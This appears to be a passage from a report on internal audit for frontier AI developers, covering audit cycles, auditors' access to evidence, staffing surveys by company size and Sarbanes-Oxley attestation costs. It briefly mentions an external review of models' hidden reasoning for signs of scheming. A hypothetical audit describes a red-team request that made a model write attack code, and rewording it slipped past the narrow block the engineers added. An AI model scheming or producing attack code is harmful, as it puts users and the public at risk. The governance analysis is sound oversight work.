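Companies commonly audit their riskiest areas once a year and the least risky every two or three years. Gomez and colleagues think an annual cycle suits governance, which changes slowly, but they note that major AI models come out roughly every 110 days. A yearly audit of the safety tests would therefore cover about one release in three.

Quarterly audits would keep up better, but they take a lot of the engineers' time as well as the auditors'. Gomez and colleagues would reserve twice-yearly or quarterly audits for the riskiest areas, or for a period after a serious incident. They suggest handling unexpected issues with ad hoc reviews that deliver limited assurance within six to eight weeks. These "rapid" reviews take at least 50% longer than the longest engagement in Schuett's blueprint, which is another reason to doubt his range of two to four weeks.

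Even a six-week review may be too slow, because companies often use a new model internally long before they announce it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, reports that Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, for at least six weeks before the company announced it. Even if a six-week review had begun on the first day of internal use, it might have ended only around the announcement. A review that began at the announcement would have missed that period entirely.

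The fastest option is continuous auditing, in which software checks controls all the time, for example by flagging every login to a restricted model. This spares engineers repeated requests for evidence, but someone has to build and maintain the software, protect the data it collects and audit the software itself. Continuous auditing works best for things a computer can count, and would help little in finding out whether the safety lead felt able to object to a release.

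An improvement that takes fewer resources is to update the audit plan more often, which mostly requires the chief audit executive's time. The auditors would do the same number of audits, but on more current risks. Gomez and colleagues regard an annual plan with periodic updates as the minimum for a frontier developer.

### What the auditors may see

The conclusions an auditor can draw depend on the evidence. Gomez and colleagues distinguish four kinds of evidence, and the more revealing kinds are generally more sensitive.

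Structural information, such as organisation charts, policies and board minutes, shows what the company intends. Procedural information, such as written procedures and system documentation, lets auditors judge whether a control is sensibly designed. They need operational information from interviews, walkthroughs and incident records to find out whether people use the control properly. Technical information covers model weights, logs and raw test results. Auditors need it to properly examine a model or its security, but a leak could be catastrophic.

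Auditors can do useful work without full access. METR reviewed OpenAI's tests of whether people could retrain its model gpt-oss-120b to be dangerous, and made recommendations from the documentation alone. METR could therefore comment on the method, but it hadn't tested the model itself.

A company can give auditors partial access in several ways. It can give general auditors the policies and let only technical specialists access the model. It can put sensitive material in a "clean room", a computer environment with no outside connection, clipboard or screen capture. It can also limit the time and the number of queries, as OpenAI did when Apollo Research examined the hidden reasoning of the o3 and o4-mini models for signs of scheming. If the auditors still can't see what they need, Gomez and colleagues want them to offer only limited assurance and explain in the report what was missing.

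### The profession's own framework

The IIA (2024) publishes an *Artificial Intelligence Auditing Framework*, which updates guidance from 2017 and 2018. Schuett found the older passages on internal audit short and somewhat outdated. The current edition covers governance, management and internal audit, has more on generative AI than before, and includes a checklist for auditors new to the subject. It was still current in August 2026, when IIA Belgium's *IIA AI Knowledge Center* (2026) announced new tools for applying it. These include the four questionnaires in the IIA's *AI Framework Support Tools*, which cover the audit committee, the board, the risk managers and the rest of management.

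A developer's auditors could use this material to review the company's AI strategy, data controls or cybersecurity. But the IIA wrote the framework for organisations at any stage of adopting AI, most of which buy or use AI systems rather than train frontier models. The IIA's summary does not mention tests for dangerous capabilities or the theft of model weights. The auditors would have to design those checks themselves, perhaps starting from Gomez and colleagues' list of evidence and tests.

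### One audit from start to finish

Schuett points out that directors may believe their company's safety framework works, unaware that staff never implemented parts of it. An audit could reveal such gaps. For example, just after a developer releases a model, the chief audit executive could assign two auditors for four weeks to check whether the company did everything its safety framework requires before a release.

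In the first week, the auditors read the framework and break it down into 14 steps that they can check. For four of these steps, the evidence and tests might look like this:

| Required step | Evidence | What the auditors do |
|---|---|---|
| Test the version that customers will get | Test records and model files | Compare digital fingerprints of the tested and released versions |
| Test the model's hacking ability thoroughly | Raw results and interviews with the testers | Check whether the testers gave the model tools and enough attempts |
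| Address serious findings from the red team | The unedited red-team report and change logs | Reword the successful attacks and try them again |
| Have the safety committee consider all results before it approves the release | Minutes, messages and file dates | Put the events in order and look for unresolved objections |

The fingerprints match, and the hacking tests are thorough. But the safety committee approved the release on a Tuesday, two days before the red team filed its report. According to the minutes, somebody "expected no problems", but the red team had found a type of request that made the model write working attack code in nine of 50 attempts. On the Friday, engineers blocked the exact wording the red team had used, and on the Monday the company released the model. When the auditors reword the request, it still works in six of 50 attempts.

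The chief audit executive reports to the audit committee that the company completed 13 of the 14 steps. The report has to make clear that the missing step is the most important one, because 13 out of 14 sounds good. In the format that Gomez and colleagues suggest, the finding has a rating (high) and a description of what happened and its likely impact. The committee that approved the release did not know about a serious weakness, which customers can still exploit. The auditors recommend that the release software require that committee to confirm it has read the red-team report, and that the committee reconsider its approval of this model.

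The head of safety agrees to the first recommendation, and the report lists her as its owner, with a six-week deadline. She rejects the second because she thinks the attack code would be little help to a real criminal. The chief audit executive disagrees, fails to persuade the chief executive and takes the matter to the board. The directors, who now know about the dispute, have to decide whether to restrict a model that is already earning money.

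The auditors counted "address serious findings" as complete because the engineers did respond and the framework doesn't define "address". Power's objection applies here, since the framework is vague and the auditors checked only whether staff had followed it. Checking only compliance can also lower a company's rating. G42, an AI company, promised independent internal audits to verify compliance with its policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave it only 25% for internal audit, because such audits may not cover whether the company identifies the right risks and has controls that work.

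So the audit should also ask whether the framework would have caught the danger if everyone had followed it. For example, if the framework applied only to public releases, and the developer's staff had used the model for six weeks before its release with none of the safeguards that customers get, an auditor who checked only for compliance would have nothing to report about those six weeks.

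## Surveys of how audit staff grows with company size

The audit in the last example took two auditors four weeks. Data from other industries, where researchers and professional bodies have counted audit staff for decades, give some idea of how many companies could spare two auditors. Some of their surveys measure which companies have internal audit at all, and others measure how many auditors work at the companies that have it. The difference matters most for small companies, because a survey sent only to heads of internal audit leaves out companies without one.

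### Which companies have internal audit

In 2000, no Australian rule required listed companies to have internal audit, so most that had it did so by choice. Goodwin-Stewart and Kent, in *The use of internal audit by Australian companies*, combined survey answers from 450 listed companies with data from their annual reports. Of these companies, 154 (34%) used internal audit, and a quarter of those outsourced it entirely.

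Goodwin-Stewart and Kent then estimated how the odds of using internal audit varied with each of 18 characteristics, holding the other 17 constant. Size, measured by total assets, mattered most. By their estimates, a company with ten times the assets of an otherwise similar company had about three times the odds. If the smaller company had a one-in-three chance of using internal audit, the larger one's chance would be roughly 60%. Companies with a separate risk management committee had about twice the odds of similar companies without one, so companies seem to use internal audit alongside their other risk work rather than in place of it.

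Ismael and Roberts (2018), in *Factors affecting the voluntary use of internal audit*, found a similar pattern among 332 non-financial companies on the London Stock Exchange's main market in 2009. UK companies had to disclose whether they had internal audit and, if they didn't, explain why, so Ismael and Roberts could use annual reports instead of relying on companies to return a questionnaire. They left out the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, because all its non-financial companies had internal audit. Of the 332 companies, 62% had it, either in-house or outsourced. The share was 84% in the FTSE 250, which covers the next-largest companies, 60% in the SmallCap index and 21% in the Fledgling index, which covers the smallest.

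The samples are nine years apart and the Australian one includes some tiny companies, so it would be a mistake to attribute the gap between 34% and 62% to the UK's disclosure rule. Ismael and Roberts argue that the rule works well, because the companies that seem to need internal audit tend to have it. But larger companies were also more likely to have it in Australia, which had no such rule.

The most common reason UK companies gave for not having internal audit was that it would be inappropriate for their size and complexity. Others wrote that their existing controls were sufficient. Oxford BioMedica, which develops gene therapies, was among the companies that cited size and complexity. A mistake at a company like that could injure patients however few people work there, although drug regulators also check its work.

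Ismael and Roberts also found that companies were less likely to have internal audit when their directors owned more of the shares. This fits the principal-agent argument, which is weakest where the owners run the company. They also cite an earlier study of 186 Australian family businesses, in which demand for internal audit was unrelated to company size. An AI developer whose founders own and run it may resemble a family business more than a listed company. If so, growth alone may not lead it to hire internal auditors.

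Neither profitability nor liquidity had a significant relationship with internal audit, so a shortage of money alone doesn't seem to explain why some companies had no auditors.

Both studies measure size by total assets. Using headcount instead would make little difference for most companies, but it would for Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which has raised $7 billion and has between 33 and 50 staff. Unless it has already spent most of that money, SSI has far more assets than the average company in the Australian sample, which had about A$1.8 billion. One would expect a company with SSI's assets to have internal audit, but not one with its headcount.

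### How many auditors they have

Of the Australian companies, 115 had their own audit staff. They had 5.3 auditors on average, but a few large teams raised that figure, and almost 60% of the companies had only one or two. Companies with ten times the assets had only about 3.7 more auditors on average.

In *A post-SOX examination of factors associated with the size of internal audit*, Anderson, Christ and colleagues (2012) surveyed 173 public and private companies after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX), a 2002 US law on financial controls. Larger companies again had more auditors, as did those with more foreign subsidiaries, better-governed audit committees or an audit team whose mission included IT. Companies had fewer auditors if they outsourced more of their assurance and compliance work, or if a larger share of their auditors held the profession's main certificate. The link with certification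 may exist because qualified auditors get more done, or because small teams can't afford to train people. Either way, headcount is an unreliable measure of how much auditing a company gets.

These researchers used linear regression, which assumes that each additional 1,000 employees comes with the same number of additional auditors, whether the company has 500 employees or 15,000. Taking the logarithm of size first allows for a curve, but the researcher chooses its shape in advance.

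In *Information Asymmetries and Intra-Company Monitoring*, Eulerich and Lohmann (2022) estimated the shape of the relationship between company size and audit staff from the data instead of assuming it in advance. They sent 1,916 questionnaires to heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland and got 283 usable responses, from companies with between 30 and 17,200 employees. They divided that range into ten equal intervals and fitted a separate curve in each, requiring the curves to join smoothly. This kind of curve, called a spline, can wiggle to follow every unusual company in the sample, so they used a method that penalises wiggles. It sets the size of the penalty by estimating how well the curve would predict companies outside the sample. If a straight line fits best, the result is close to a straight line.

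The number of auditors rose with the number of employees, but by less and less, until the company had about 10,000 employees. Beyond that it fell slightly, although the sample has so few companies of that size that the fall may not be real. Eulerich and Lohmann suggest that larger audit teams are more efficient, so a growing company eventually stops needing more auditors.

Companies with more subsidiaries had fewer auditors, up to 50 subsidiaries, and beyond that the curve was flat. (One sentence in the article's discussion reverses this relationship by mistake.) Eulerich and Lohmann suggest that separate legal entities may make responsibilities clearer, which leaves less for auditors to uncover, or that misconduct may be harder to catch in a subsidiary, which makes auditing it less worthwhile. The result looks fragile, though, because the number of subsidiaries had no significant relationship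 with audit staff when they left the number of employees out of the model.

The curve gives limited detail about small companies. Each interval covers about 1,700 employees, so nearly half of the sample falls in the first one. That makes the general trend there fairly certain, but a single smooth curve covers companies from 30 employees to more than 1,700, so it is unlikely to show what changes as a company grows from 50 people to 400.

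Size also explains only part of the variation in audit staff. Even with all the other characteristics included, the model accounts for just over a third of it. Banks and insurers had about eight more auditors than otherwise similar companies, which is more than the median company had in total. In a linear version of the model, being a bank or insurer was associated with as many additional auditors as having 6,100 more employees. Eulerich and Lohmann had expected a gap like this because financial companies face larger and more complex risks and much stricter regulation. Audit capacity can evidently depend on more than headcount, at least in an industry where supervisors insist on it.

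### Auditors per 1,000 staff

The median company in Eulerich and Lohmann's sample had 1,800 employees, and the median audit team had five people. The ratio of these medians is about 2.8 auditors per 1,000 staff. At that rate, an AI developer with 50 staff would have 0.14 auditors, one with 400 would have 1.1 and one with 3,000 would have 8.3. Schuett's starting team of three would match a company of about 1,100 staff.

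If a full-time auditor works 46 weeks a year, 0.14 auditors provide a little over six weeks of work. The audit in the last section's example took eight person-weeks, so the 50-person developer couldn't quite complete one such audit a year.

These numbers are only a rough guide, partly because the median company by staff and the median company by auditors may be different companies. Three invented companies show how misleading this could be:

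| Company | Staff | Auditors | Auditors per 1,000 staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 5 | 10 |
| B | 1,800 | 2 | 1.1 |
| C | 9,000 | 12 | 1.3 |

The median number of staff is 1,800 and the median number of auditors is five, so the ratio of the medians is again 2.8 per 1,000. None of the three companies has a ratio close to that. Using averages avoids this problem but gives more weight to large companies. In Eulerich and Lohmann's sample, the averages are 8.1 auditors and 3,401 employees, or 2.4 auditors per 1,000 employees. At that ratio, the 3,000-person developer would have seven auditors rather than eight.

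A bigger problem is that using any single ratio assumes auditors increase in proportion to staff. In the linear version of Eulerich and Lohmann's model, each additional 1,000 employees was associated with about 1.1 more auditors. That is much less than the ratio of 2.8 per 1,000, which suggests that a company with internal audit needs a minimum number of auditors however few employees it has. The smallest company in the sample had 30 employees and at least one auditor, or at least 33 per 1,000.

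North American data show the same pattern. The Internal Audit Foundation's *2025 North American Pulse of Internal Audit* (2025) is an annual survey by a research body linked to the IIA. Among organisations with 500 or fewer employees, only 38% had audit teams of one to three people, while 52% had four to nine and 10% had ten to 24. So 62% of these organisations had at least eight auditors per 1,000 staff. At the ratio of 2.8 per 1,000, they would have had at most 1.4 auditors each.

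A typical organisation with 500 staff may have fewer than four auditors, because everyone who answered the survey worked in internal audit, so it could not count organisations without it. Suppose 21 of 100 small companies have internal audit, the same proportion as in the UK's Fledgling index, and each of the 21 has two auditors. A survey of audit heads would give an average of two auditors per company, but the average across all 100 is 0.42, and the typical company has none.

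Eulerich and Lohmann's sample has the same limitation. Every company in it had at least one auditor, so the data can't show whether a company of 50 people would have any. The figure of 0.14 doesn't describe any real company very well, because a 50-person developer without internal audit has no auditors, and one with it probably has at least one person, full-time or on contract. The newer *Enquete 2026* (2026), from DIIR, IIA Austria and IIA Switzerland, covers the same three countries and had 699 participants, which might be enough to estimate the curve for small companies in more detail. But it also surveyed internal audit teams, so even a larger sample would leave out companies that have none.

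### Staffing and cuts in 2025

The most recent North American figures come from the Internal Audit Foundation's *2026 North American Pulse of Internal Audit* (2026), for which 373 audit leaders answered questions between October and December 2025. About 84% of them were in the United States. The survey recorded the size of each organisation only as a band, but the limits of each band show how high or low the number of auditors per 1,000 staff could be:

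| Organisation's staff | Average auditors | Auditors per 1,000 staff |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 or fewer | 7.7 | At least 1.5 |
| 5,001 to 10,000 | 17.0 | 1.7 to 3.4 |
| 10,001 to 50,000 | 27.7 | 0.6 to 2.8 |
| More than 50,000 | 72.8 | Less than 1.5 |

The largest organisations have the most auditors but fewer per employee than those with 5,001 to 10,000 staff. The average number of auditors keeps rising after 10,000 employees, unlike in Eulerich and Lohmann's European curve. One reason is that banks and insurers with more than 50,000 staff averaged 320 auditors, compared with 84 at manufacturers of that size. Privately held companies outside finance averaged about 13 auditors both at 5,001 to 10,000 staff and at more than 50,000. That looks more like the European curve, but only 29 such companies took part, so a few unusual ones could have produced it.

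Team sizes also vary widely around these averages. In the 2025 edition, 19% of all audit teams had one to three people, and nearly a third of organisations with more than 10,000 employees had fewer than ten auditors. Chartered IIA's *Internal audit in 2022* (2022), a survey of 264 audit professionals in the UK and Ireland, found that 53% of teams had five or fewer auditors.

Internal audit staff also don't spend all their time on independent checks. In the 2026 edition, 86% of audit heads had at least one other area of responsibility, most often fraud investigation. About a third were also responsible for their organisation's risk management programme, which internal audit is supposed to check. On average, teams spent a quarter of their time giving advice rather than assurance. A team of two would therefore have the equivalent of one and a half people for assurance, minus any time the audit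 head spends on other duties.

The share of audit leaders who reported staff cuts rose from 11% to 18% in 2025, and the share who reported budget cuts rose from 11% to 19%. Journal of Accountancy's *Audit report card* compares this with the financial crisis, when the share reporting staff cuts peaked at 19% in 2009. Budget cuts were less common at financial firms (9%) and more common at privately held companies outside finance (28%), though the 28% represents only about eight of 29 companies.

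Audit leaders have also become less satisfied with their funding. The share who considered it mostly or completely sufficient fell from 53% to 45%, while the share who considered it insufficient rose from 22% to 30%. Of those who saw their team as fully or almost fully aligned with the organisation's strategy, 59% considered their funding sufficient, compared with 29% of those who saw their team as only somewhat aligned.

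The Internal Audit Foundation suggests that audit teams whose work is visibly linked to strategy tend to have better resources. That could be because auditors aligned with strategy work on the risks that matter most, or because executives prefer to pay for auditors who agree with them. The second would be a form of the capture by management that Schuett worries about. The survey collected only audit leaders' own opinions, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

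### Spending as a share of revenue

Most companies spend a small share of their revenue on internal audit. According to The IIA's *Internal Audit Is an Affordable, High-Value Investor Protection*, 91% of 158 listed US companies with internal audit spent less than 0.8% of revenue on it. The median budget was $1.3 million, or 0.6% of sales, in the lowest of three revenue bands and $1.8 million, or 0.09%, in the highest. Budgets would be expected to follow this pattern if much of the cost is fixed. In the UK and Ireland, 85% of audit heads put their budget at 0.5% of revenue or less.

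These figures come from organisations with an interest in promoting internal audit. The IIA promotes the profession, and the document with the US figures is advocacy, as its title suggests. It presents the low share of revenue as a sign of good value, but the share measures only what internal audit costs, not what companies get for the money. The Chartered IIA, the profession's body in the UK and Ireland, produced its survey with a recruitment firm that specialises in auditors. It believes organisations would gain from slightly larger audit budgets, but its survey didn't measure any gains. These interests don't make the headcounts wrong, but they are a reason to be careful with the conclusions.

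A share of revenue is an even worse guide for small developers than a share of headcount. The median team in the lowest US revenue band had six auditors, at a cost of very roughly $217,000 each per year, including overheads. A company that spent 0.6% of its revenue on audit would need sales of about $36 million to afford one auditor. With sales of $2 million, it would have $12,000 a year, enough for about three weeks of an auditor's time. SSI had no revenue as of July 2026, so it would spend nothing on audit.

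### What other companies' staffing can tell AI developers

A developer could use these surveys to find out whether it has fewer auditors than other companies of its size, but not whether it has enough. The Chartered IIA acknowledges that benchmarking reflects the current state of the profession and can't establish best practice. If most companies have too few auditors, a developer that matches the median does too.

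The audit leaders who described their funding as insufficient may well be right, but most managers would like a larger budget. Eulerich and Lohmann take seriously the possibility that some audit teams are too big. Companies had almost three fewer auditors if either the audit committee or the supervisory board signed the annual audit plan, and fewer still if both did. Eulerich and Lohmann's explanation is that closer oversight stops audit heads from expanding their teams unnecessarily. These boards may also have simply been unwilling to spend enough on audit. Deciding between these explanations would require data on whether companies with more auditors have fewer problems.

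An AI developer might need a different number of auditors from an ordinary company of the same size, because the work is different. Audit leaders in the 2026 edition planned to spend 16% of their effort on financial reporting and 15% on regulatory compliance. At organisations subject to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, financial reporting took up 30%. Cybersecurity and other IT together made up 17%. If a developer with 3,000 staff had 8.3 auditors and divided their time in the same way, only 1.4 of them would work on cybersecurity and IT. The list of audit areas does not include dangerous capabilities or safety testing, so to cover them the developer would have to take time from other areas or hire more people.

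It is also unclear whether AI developers follow the general pattern. The information industry made up only 2% of respondents to the 2026 survey, or about seven organisations, and the survey doesn't identify AI developers separately. The Australian data are from 2000 and the British data from 2009, before any company was selling large language models.

If AI developers follow the pattern of audit staff growing with company size, two developers with 400 staff each would have about the same number of auditors, even if one's models could do much more harm than the other's.

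## Measured effects of internal audit and of control rules on small companies

Eulerich and Lohmann point out that companies usually can't link spending on internal audit to a direct financial return, so they are tempted to cut it. Researchers have mostly looked instead at errors in financial reporting, which can be counted because listed companies have to disclose them. They have also studied a US law that imposes expensive checks on listed companies but exempts many of the smaller ones. The law is a useful test of what happens when small organisations have to pay for independent scrutiny.

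### Does internal audit reduce risk?

*Are Internal Audits Associated with Reductions in Perceived Risk?* (Carcello, Eulerich and colleagues, 2020) compared audited business units with matched unaudited units of the same company, using ratings from the head of each unit. The heads of the audited units reported a larger fall in risk and a larger improvement in performance.

This design rules out some alternative explanations, such as a quiet year for the whole company or a new chief executive, because both units would have benefited. But auditors tend to visit the riskiest units first, and a unit that has just had an unusually bad year will often improve without any help. Matching solves this only if the two units started with similar problems. The ratings are also opinions, and a manager who has spent weeks answering auditors' questions and fixing what they found has good reason to believe,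 or at least to say, that the unit is now safer. The ratings therefore show that perceived risk fell, but not whether actual risk did.

Material weaknesses are a less subjective measure. A material weakness is a flaw in a company's financial controls that could plausibly let a serious error into the accounts. In *The role of the internal audit function in the disclosure of material weaknesses*, Lin, Pizzini and colleagues (2011) studied 214 US companies. Companies disclosed fewer weaknesses when their internal auditors were better educated or followed up on earlier problems, and more when their internal and external auditors coordinated their work.

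Auditors who work together probably find more of the weaknesses that already exist; it seems unlikely that coordination makes controls worse. Suppose one company has ten weaknesses and discloses the three it knows about, while another has five and discloses them all. The second has better controls and better auditors, but it looks worse in the data. Ranking AI developers by the number of safety incidents they report has the same problem.

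*Does Internal Audit Function Quality Deter Management Misconduct?* (Ege, 2013) examines misconduct by senior managers, which is closer to what Schuett wants auditors to catch. Companies with better internal audit were less likely to have such misconduct, even after Ege controlled for the quality of the board, the audit committee and the external auditor. These controls make it less likely that good boards explain the result. But honest executives may be more willing than dishonest ones to pay for good auditors, which could also explain it.

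*Internal Audit Competency and Financial Reporting Quality* (2023) used LinkedIn data to follow individual auditors' careers. It found that companies with larger, more experienced and better-educated audit teams had fewer material weaknesses and misstatements. But companies also responded to a weakness or misstatement by improving their audit teams, mainly by adding people and experience. A study that looked only at the year after such a problem might therefore find stronger audit teams at companies with worse records.

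Following companies over time helps with this, and the companies that improved their audit teams were more likely to fix their weaknesses. But an embarrassed board might also replace the finance chief and buy new accounting software in the same year, which would make it hard to tell how much the auditors contributed.

Most of this research compares better internal audit with worse, but a small developer first has to decide whether to have any. *Determinants and consequences of internal audit functions within colleges and universities* compares US institutions with and without internal audit. Colleges with more students, larger endowments, public funding or an audit committee were more likely to have it. Those that had it reported fewer material weaknesses in their major programmes and received more federal grants. The analysis first models which colleges choose to have internal audit, then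 uses that model to allow for differences between the two groups. It can only allow for differences that appear in the data, so good management could still explain why a college has internal audit, tidy accounts and successful grant applications.

None of these studies assigned audits at random, so none can prove that internal audit caused the improvement. Carcello and colleagues' comparison within companies and the LinkedIn data over time are stronger evidence of causation than the others. The results are mostly consistent, and internal audit probably improves financial reporting at least a little, but the size of the effect is much less certain.

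### Independence and competence together

Abbott, Daugherty and colleagues (2016), in *Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality*, tested whether the competence and independence of internal audit work separately or only in combination. They concluded that internal audit needs both to monitor financial reporting effectively.

A crude model of an auditor's usefulness scores competence and independence from 0 to 1 and multiplies the two. A brilliant auditor who takes orders from the finance chief might score 0.9 for competence and 0.1 for independence, for a result of 0.09. An independent auditor who doesn't understand the work gets the same result. An auditor who scores 0.5 on both gets 0.25. If the scores were added instead, all three auditors would be rated equally useful.

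Small AI developers are likely to struggle to find reviewers who are both competent and independent. Two engineers who review their own company's safety tests are competent but not independent. The company could instead use an independent contractor who usually audits expense claims, but that person may not understand the tests. If Abbott and colleagues' result holds outside finance, either arrangement may be close to useless rather than half as good as a proper audit.

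The independence of internal audit can depend on who appoints its head. *CEO involvement in selecting CAE, internal audit competency and independence* reports that financial reporting was of high quality only where the chief executive had no part in appointing the chief audit executive. The result held under two estimation methods. It may partly reflect the kind of chief executive who is willing to stay out of the decision. Even so, a large developer could easily require its chief executive to stay out, though this would be much harder at a start-up where the chief executive is one of three directors.

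Interviews provide good evidence of how capture happens, which statistics like these can't show. Schuett cites research on how hard auditors find it to stay independent of senior management, including work by Guénin-Paracini and colleagues (2015) and by Mélanie Roussy (2013). Roussy interviewed internal auditors in Quebec's public sector, who came across more as helpers and protectors of the top manager than as watchdogs for the audit committee. This can happen without threats or bribes, because auditors work with the manager all year and meet the committee only occasionally. Roussy's study covered only one province's public sector, so it can't show how common capture is elsewhere.

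Gomez and colleagues recommend that AI developers co-source internal audit, sharing the work with outside auditors, but the evidence on this is not encouraging. Jokipii and Di Meo (2019) describe an earlier study in which companies that co-sourced more of their internal audit had more frequent material weaknesses. Their internal auditors were also less likely to report to the audit committee. Outsiders may find more problems, or companies in trouble may call in outsiders. Some companies may also treat co-sourced audit as a service for management, in which case it loses the independence that was supposed to be its main advantage.

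A Malaysian study, *Internal audit function, board quality and financial reporting quality*, raises similar doubts about outsourcing. It treats abnormal accruals, the part of reported profit that a company's cash flows and normal business don't explain, as a sign of unreliable accounts. Companies with better internal audit at first appeared to have more abnormal accruals, but the relationship reversed when the analysis excluded companies that outsourced internal audit or had political connections. Outsourced auditors may therefore be less effective, although the result should be treated with caution because it depends so heavily on which companies are included.

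### What the stock exchanges require

The New York Stock Exchange requires its listed companies to have internal audit, which they can outsource to anyone except the firm that audits their accounts. The requirement makes the exchange a poor place to study whether internal audit works, because no listed company is permanently without it.

Nasdaq, which lists many younger and smaller companies, proposed a similar rule in early 2013. It too would have let companies outsource the work. Many of the companies that commented objected, often because of the cost to smaller companies, and Nasdaq withdrew the proposal within months.

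The objections show what companies were willing to pay for, but they don't measure what internal audit would have done for them or their investors. They do suggest that small companies find a mandatory audit function too expensive to accept without protest, even when they can outsource it. A regulator that required one at every AI developer should probably expect the same reaction.

### Section 404 and its exemptions

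A better test comes from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report to Congress by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examines Section 404, which has two parts that are easy to confuse.

Section 404(a) requires a listed company's management to assess the company's financial controls each year and publish its conclusion. Section 404(b) requires the company's outside auditor to examine the controls too and to give an opinion, called an attestation, on management's assessment. The auditor has to test controls that an ordinary audit of the accounts might not cover, such as whether a second person really approves every large payment.

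An attestation is an external audit, but it has a lot in common with what Schuett wants for AI developers, because someone independent of management checks the company's controls as well as its results. Internal auditors also spend much of their time on the same controls.

Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, have gradually exempted more of these companies from the attestation. These were the rules as of June 2025. Public float is the market value of the shares that public investors hold.

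| Company | Management's own assessment | Outside auditor's attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Public float under $75 million | Required | Exempt |
| Float of $75 million to under $700 million, revenue under $100 million | Required | Exempt |
| Float of $75 million to under $700 million, revenue of $100 million or more | Required | Required |
| Float of $700 million or more | Required | Required |
| "Emerging growth company" with revenue under $1.235 billion, for up to five years | Required | Exempt |

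The SEC repeatedly postponed the attestation requirement for companies in the first row until 2010, when Congress exempted them permanently. The exemption for emerging growth companies followed in 2012. The SEC added the exemption in the second row in 2020, mainly for companies such as biotechnology firms, which can have a high market value for years before they sell anything.

Supporters of the act cite these exemptions in its defence. Coates (2025) told a House subcommittee that the act had never imposed "one size fits all" rules, and that control systems existed long before it. Critics wanted the exemptions to go further. In 2011 the SEC's staff considered extending them to companies with a float between $75 million and $250 million, and found no specific evidence that the savings would justify the loss of protection for investors (Claims Journal, 2011).

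### What an attestation costs

GAO estimated the cost from 98 companies that lost their exemption between 2019 and 2023. The median company's audit fees rose by $219,000, or 13%, in the year of the change. Fees also rose by a median of $80,000 the year before, because some companies paid for a trial run, and by a median of $47,000 the year after. They then levelled off at the higher amount.

The $219,000 increase is about what US companies pay for one internal auditor, according to the IIA's figures. Some of it might reflect growth, since companies usually lose the exemption by getting bigger. When GAO controlled for revenue, companies that needed an attestation still paid 19% more than exempt ones. GAO warns that its sample isn't representative of all US companies.

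The cost can be much higher for an individual company. A representative of an exempt biotechnology firm told GAO that losing the exemption would raise its audit fees from $500,000 to $1 million and add $400,000 in internal costs. A firm like that could hire several scientists with the money, and some companies have told the SEC they would.

Larger companies spend more on compliance in total but a smaller share of their revenue. A 2023 survey by the consultancy Protiviti, which GAO cites, found internal compliance costs of $1 million to $1.3 million for companies with revenue between $1 billion and $10 billion, and about $1.8 million for those above $10 billion. If a company with $1 billion in revenue spends $1 million and one with $20 billion spends $1.8 million, the smaller company spends about 11 times as large a share of its revenue.

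An earlier GAO report, described in Fox News' *Sarbanes-Oxley Takes Toll on Smaller Firms*, found a gap of nearly the same size. Companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees per $100 of revenue, against 13 cents for companies worth over $1 billion. Much of the gap probably came from the fixed cost of auditing any company's accounts. Critics blamed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but the SEC had postponed the compliance deadline for small companies until 2007.

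The cost of complying with a rule can rise even when its text stays the same. One audit committee member told GAO that the hours auditors spent testing the company's controls rose from 3,000 in 2012 to 8,000 in 2024, and that the fees rose from about $900,000 to $3 million. The member blamed the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms, for demanding more and more documentation. PCAOB officials replied that the standard had not changed since 2007 and that their approach to inspections had stayed consistent. Both could be right if audit firms have become more cautious about what an inspector might criticise. An AI developer's first-year estimate of the cost of a new audit rule may therefore not hold in later years.

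Allen and Lewis-Western (2025) told the same subcommittee that their research had found that financial regulation can also impose important indirect costs on companies of any size. If so, exempting small companies removes only part of the burden, and only for some of the companies that bear it.

### Companies on either side of the line

It is harder to work out whether the checks are worth the money, because companies that need an attestation are larger than those that don't, and large companies differ from small ones in many other ways. In a 2010 article in the *Journal of Finance*, Peter Iliev addressed this by comparing companies just above and just below the $75 million threshold. A company with a float of $76 million should be very similar to one with $74 million, but in 2004 the first had to comply with Section 404 and the second could wait. If the two groups then diverge, the rule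 is the most likely reason.

Iliev found that complying with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act made companies report their earnings more conservatively, as the act intended. But it also imposed costs, and on balance it reduced the market value of small companies.

This is some of the strongest causal evidence available on forcing a small company to pay for checks, and it doesn't favour the checks. But it covers the first years of the rule, when companies and auditors were still learning. The PCAOB removed some unnecessary procedures in 2007, and GAO reported in 2013 that the cost of attestation had fallen for companies of all sizes since 2004. Market value also measures only a rule's effect on shareholders. A check that cost a power company's shareholders $2 million and saved its neighbours from a $50 million accident would look like a failure by this measure.

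A threshold can also change how companies behave. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009) found signs that some exempt companies were trying to stay below $75 million to avoid an audit. They invested less, paid out more cash to shareholders and kept fewer shares in the hands of outsiders. They also reported lower earnings and more bad news, which would help to keep the share price down. Audit fees don't include the cost of investments that companies gave up to stay exempt.

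This also complicates comparisons like Iliev's, because companies just below the threshold may include those most determined to avoid scrutiny. Researchers can reduce this problem by sorting companies by the size they were before they knew where the threshold would be. An AI developer could likewise stay below a legal threshold by holding down whatever quantity it is based on.

Ge, Koester and McVay (2017) viewed the exemption less favourably than Iliev's result might suggest. They studied companies that had to publish management's assessment of their controls but didn't need an auditor's attestation. These companies saved on audit fees, but some apparently reported that their controls were effective when they weren't. They estimated that the losses from problems left unfixed were larger than the savings in fees. This estimate involved a fair amount of inference, since no auditor had checked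 the controls and the researchers had to estimate which companies' reports were wrong.

The two findings are compatible. Iliev studied the introduction of the whole section, when costs were highest, while Ge and colleagues studied the absence of the outside check in later years, when it had become cheaper. The finding by Ge and colleagues matters more for AI developers, many of which publish assessments of their own safeguards. Management's own assessments were unreliable even in accounting, where the rules for what counts as a weakness are fairly clear.

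### What the attestations catch

A company that finds a serious error in its published accounts has to correct them, which is called a restatement. If attestations prevent errors, exempt companies should restate more often.

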